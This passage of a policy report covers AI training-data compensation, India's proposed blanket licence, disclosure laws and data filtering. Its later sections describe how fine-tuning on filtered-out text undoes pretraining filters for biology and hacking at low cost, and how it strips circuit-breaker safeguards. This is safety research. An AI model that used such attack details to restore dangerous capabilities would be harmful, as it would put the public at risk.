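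Suppose staying on the platform costs the weaker creator $100 a month. Without payment for training, she must earn at least $100 from sales or she will leave. The platform doesn't want to lose her data, so it keeps the price of human-made pictures low enough for her to find customers. Now suppose the platform has to share its AI revenue and she receives $120 for her data. She'll stay even if she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of human-made pictures, and her customers switch to AI.

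The AI is no better or cheaper than before, but requiring payment has removed the platform's reason to protect her sales. Luo and colleagues find that both creators earn more and the total benefit rises, but customers and the platform are worse off. As AI improves, the better creator loses sales too. The result holds if writing prompts takes moderate effort, but if it takes a lot, customers go back to buying pictures. Paying creators according to how much each picture contributes to the AI, instead of equally, might leave the weaker creator with too little to stay.

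This logic depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. It fits a platform that needs renewed permission or a constant supply of new pictures, but not a chatbot developer that already has a novelist's books and doesn't sell them. That developer would lose nothing if she left, and it has no control over the books' price. Compensation also hurts consumers in Luo and colleagues' analysis but benefits them in Peukert's, mainly because Peukert assumes that payment leads to more new work and better AI, while Luo and colleagues assume the AI is equally good with and without payment.

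### India's proposed mandatory licence

India has come closest to proposing Peukert's scheme. In December 2025, a committee under the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper on a mandatory licence covering all lawfully accessed works. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports that the committee rejected both a broad extension of fair dealing, India's nearest equivalent of fair use, and an exception for commercial text and data mining. The committee also rejected voluntary licensing, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

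Under India's proposal, copyright owners couldn't opt out. Developers would pay a percentage of their revenue to a new central body, which would pass the money through collecting societies to owners who had registered their works. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) calls this probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to have copyright owners paid for the use of their works in AI. It mainly criticizes the proposal for paying only copyright owners, although AI affects a much wider range of people and institutions that produce information.

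*Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at an Indian law school, raises several objections to the working paper's royalty proposal related to competition. The proposal sets no minimum revenue, so a startup would owe royalties from its first sale even while losing money. It calculates royalties on worldwide revenue, which gives foreign companies a reason to train elsewhere and then sell their models in India, an option that would be harder for Indian developers. The centre also expects each creator's share to be negligible once millions have registered.

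The proposed licence would also cover past training, but its requirement for lawful access would apply only to future training. A company that had trained on pirated books could therefore get permission afterwards by paying the royalty, while a newcomer would need lawful copies from the start. This would strengthen the advantage of established developers, which a statutory licence is supposed to reduce.

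A court has since made the scheme less urgent for developers. In July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using articles from the news agency ANI before trial. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge provisionally found the training to be fair dealing on the facts of the case. The judge also thought that needing licences from multiple sources would make developing a language model "economically unviable". That is a good objection to negotiated licences, but a much weaker one to the committee's plan, under which a developer would need only one licence.

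The plan has not advanced since. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported on October 4 that the committee had still not prepared its second working paper, which the government had promised by February.

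## Judging the effect on competition over safety

A company racing to release the best model has a reason to cut its safety testing short. Data rules and prices could affect this competition by changing how fast developers race, how much they spend on safety, who can examine their models, or which dangerous abilities spread. Researchers have tested part of this directly by removing dangerous material from training data. The rest of the evidence is indirect, and most conclusions are inferred from what data costs and who pays for it.

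### Speed and safety budgets

If data became expensive enough, developers might train new models less often, which would leave more time for testing. They might also cut their safety teams' budgets to pay for the data. Either effect would occur only if data costs were large relative to a developer's other costs. The leading companies spend far more on computing than on data, so the supply of chips probably limits the pace of development much more than licences do.

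A single large legal bill could still matter to a safety team, because such teams cost much less than computing. Suppose a company employs 500 safety researchers at $1 million a year each. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement would pay them for three years. But a company doesn't have to take a settlement out of its safety budget, and one with fast-growing revenue can pay for both. Small public projects have less choice, because if their few engineers spend months checking licences, they have less time for other work, including safety tests.

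### The number of developers

High data costs could help safety by keeping newcomers out. Three developers can agree on a common safety standard more easily than thirty, and a regulator has fewer companies to inspect. The objection is that a few companies would then control a powerful technology, with fewer outsiders able to find their mistakes.

Data costs probably hinder safety research without easing competition among leading developers. They are too small to push a leading developer out of the race, but they can stop the open and publicly funded projects whose models and data outsiders study. Safety research relies on these projects. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested removing dangerous biology from training data, using the public web collection DCLM, and released its models for others to examine. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi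 and Radford, 2026) used FineWeb-Edu for a similar purpose. If legal doubt forced such collections offline, large companies could still run these experiments in private, but few others could.

### Unequal compliance

A developer that respects opt-outs gives up text that a less careful rival, or one under another country's law, may use. If the loss were large, careful developers would fall behind, and others would learn to ignore the rules.

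The loss looks small so far, judging by Fan and colleagues' experiments and the smaller Apertus model, but it is probably larger for medicine and recent news.

Results at the frontier also don't suggest that developers outside American and European law have a decisive advantage. In July 2026, two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking tasks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models. China and the US also differ in access to chips and many other ways, so this is only weak evidence about data rules.

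The political effect could be larger than the technical one. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described the American lead as shrinking by the month. Fortune (2026) suggested that Kimi K3 could lead Washington to loosen its controls on US companies to keep them ahead, or to act more harshly against Chinese ones. A company that wants weaker data rules can likewise argue that it will fall behind foreign rivals, even if the rules barely affect its models. Before accepting that argument, governments could ask how much the rules lower the models' test scores.

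### Disclosure and lawsuits

Safety researchers have good reasons to want to see training data. They could check whether it included the questions in a safety test, since a good score means little if it did. They would also like to find the source documents for any dangerous information a model can produce.

When developers disclose their training data, copyright owners can use that information to sue. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that legal risk, especially over copyright, discourages developers from disclosing their data and makes outside safety research harder. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) reports that companies and public-interest projects both commonly cite the threat of lawsuits as their reason for sharing less.

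Lawsuits are unlikely to be the only reason developers disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and computing were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Authors cannot sue over how many chips a company used, so developers evidently also want to hide their methods from competitors. Part of the fall comes from new scoring criteria and the addition of secretive companies such as xAI, but most companies that appeared in both years also scored lower, including Meta, which lost 29 points, and OpenAI, which lost 14.

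Some governments now require developers to disclose information about their training data. California's AB 2013 tells developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted work and whether the developer bought or licensed them. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the law names no agency to enforce it, and that the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, which is less than Anthropic paid for each book in its settlement. Unless a court counted many violations, a developer with something to hide would save money by breaking the law, and Shen and colleagues warn that developers may rationally do so.

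The EU's penalties are large enough to change that calculation. Based on Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, more than the settlement. But the summary the EU requires lists only the larger web domains and contains little information about particular documents.

Neither law requires what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which lets an outsider name a document and learn whether the training data contains it. A researcher could use this to check for leaked test questions, and a virologist could check for a particular dangerous paper. But a novelist needs the same information about their book before suing. Developers therefore have strong legal reasons to resist the form of disclosure that would help safety researchers most.

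Regulators would also have to check that disclosures are true. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosure with American food labels. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the responsible agencies later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Training data disclosures are harder to check than food labels, because nobody can reconstruct a full list of sources from the finished model.

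British law doesn't require developers to publish which copyrighted works they used. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 63% of artists were unsure whether anyone had trained AI on their work.

Legislators could reduce the conflict by making disclosure less legally risky. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) suggests liability rules that encourage developers to reveal where their data came from. For example, a law might cap damages for a developer that published its sources before anyone sued. Another option is to give membership access only to a public safety institute bound by confidentiality. Courts could still order the developer to hand over its records in a lawsuit, so some developers might keep fewer records.

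Lawsuits can also make information public. Meta's private tests of pirated books came to light only because authors sued. But safety researchers can't rely on such disclosures, since a case may settle before the useful documents appear.

### How dangerous abilities spread

A company that runs its own chatbot can block requests and ban users. Once it publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model to comply with dangerous requests, and nobody can recall the copies. Distillation can also spread abilities, possibly without the original model's safeguards. Higher prices for other data should make distillation more attractive, though this is an inference. The accusations that Chinese companies used distillation don't show how much of their progress came from it.

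Open-weight models can gain dangerous skills quickly. Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. K3's successor, released three months later, solved 81%, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training data. Limits on copyrighted text would have done little to prevent this improvement, since code is plentiful and much of it has a permissive licence.

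### Removing dangerous biology from pretraining

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens from the DCLM dataset, followed by a final stage of 50 billion tokens with more specialist and instructional text.

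O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology, then searched every training document for these terms. They kept any document with fewer than two terms. In one version of the filter, a small classifier checked the remaining documents from the final training stage to identify which were a real concern. The strongest filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training did.

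The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, while random guessing would score about 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

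The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and they did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. O'Brien and colleagues found no noticeable loss on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects other than biology.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. After 10,000 training steps, the filtered models still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, because they hide knowledge the model still has. One such method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material. In the team's tests, even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing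 knowledge.

### What filtering can't prevent

A model doesn't need to remember a fact if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of defences worked when the team also fine-tuned the model.

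The resistance to fine-tuning also looks weaker when measured in money rather than training steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable text. That estimate may be slightly low, since O'Brien and colleagues reported that their models hadn't fully caught up after a fine-tuning run that cost about that much.

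The text is probably much harder to get than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, about 2,000 times as much as the computing. The comparison is rough, because that budget paid for tests as well as training text, and truly dangerous material might require more expertise. Still, the high price of specialist data is a safeguard. It may not last, because if a single dataset leaked, other attackers would only have to pay for computing.

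Filtering seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Earlier researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that a model learns a precise technical fact from a small number of documents, whereas it can pick up a tendency to insult people, or to go along with a harmful request, from almost any kind of text.

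### Later experiments

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. A page about a footballer's career might lose only the sentence about his knee operation. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both kinds of filtering worked better as models grew.

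Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict how proteins behave, and an attacker might use them to help design a more dangerous virus. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and barely affected their performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model. Anyone can download protein sequences from public databases, so the attacker pays for little besides computing.

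Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. This would make scarce text a bigger obstacle for attackers. The result comes from a 1-billion-parameter model, far smaller than those of most concern.

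Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 3 trillion parameters, is a test at a more realistic size. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from its training text and practice environments but tried to keep general coding skills. The table gives the scores on Moonshot's exploit test, taken from Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

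| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left it far better at hacking than its predecessor. One likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. Another is that K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it could have kept what K3 had already learned if Moonshot removed the material only from the additional training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering appears to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

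Moonshot's decision is a clearer case of unequal compliance than any opt-out. The company lost nine and a half points on its own test, and an attacker could download DeepSeek's model instead. A developer that removes a skill from its model protects the public only if no other open-weight model of similar ability has that skill.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Kyle O'Brien (2026), the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, worries that the paper's picture of filtering was "too rosy" and that companies may treat filtering as a complete solution. In 2025 he thought it mattered little that a model could use a document supplied by the user, since an attacker with that document could read it without help. He no longer finds this argument reassuring, because by autumn 2026 AI agents were greatly speeding up his own experiments even though he can code.

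Others doubt that filtering can work on very capable models. A reader of an earlier post by O'Brien argued that a model that knows general chemistry and physics well could work out the missing facts, and that preventing this would mean removing the science that makes it useful. Experiments on small models can't settle this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still counts filtering among the most durable defences, but recommends combining it with others, partly because researchers don't yet know which training content produces which abilities.

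### Why copyright exclusions remove different things

Fan and colleagues' opt-out filter removed 8% of a corpus's tokens and had no clear effect on general ability. O'Brien and colleagues' strongest filter removed a similar share of documents, 8.42%, and left a model able only to guess at questions about a whole area of biology. The two teams used different corpora, models and tests, but the contrast is too large for those differences to explain. A safety filter removes one subject from every site, whereas an opt-out removes everything on one website but leaves the same information on other sites.

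Medicine allows a closer comparison. Rathi and Radford removed medical text wherever it appeared in FineWeb-Edu, and their model's scores on medical exams fell to about the level of guessing. When Fan and colleagues restored text from opted-out medical sites late in training, scores on their two medical tests rose by at most 2.4 points, so their models had evidently learned most of their medicine from sites that hadn't opted out.

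Even a much stricter copyright rule would probably leave dangerous science in the training data. Copyright doesn't cover a paper's findings, so a developer can take the same facts from a review article or a textbook it has bought. Many scientific papers also have open licences, and the Common Pile corpus contains millions of them. A rule that allowed only openly licensed and public-domain text would therefore tend to remove hobby blogs and novels but keep virology. This is an inference from the corpus's contents, because the tests of Comma, the model trained on it, didn't cover dangerous biology.

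Opt-outs could make models slightly less safe. Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, so a developer that obeys every refusal may lose some reliable health reporting and keep the false claims that reporting would have corrected. Quality filters should prevent much of this, and no experiment has shown this effect in a finished model.

Copyright can also make safety filters harder to build. O'Brien and colleagues needed thousands of biology documents to choose search terms and train their classifier. If a European publisher has opted out, a company might need permission to copy the publisher's virology papers, even if it uses them only to train a filter to remove such material. Research organisations could build these filters for everyone, because publishers' opt-outs don't bind them. Legislators could also let companies copy works to build filters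 without allowing them to train a model on the same text.
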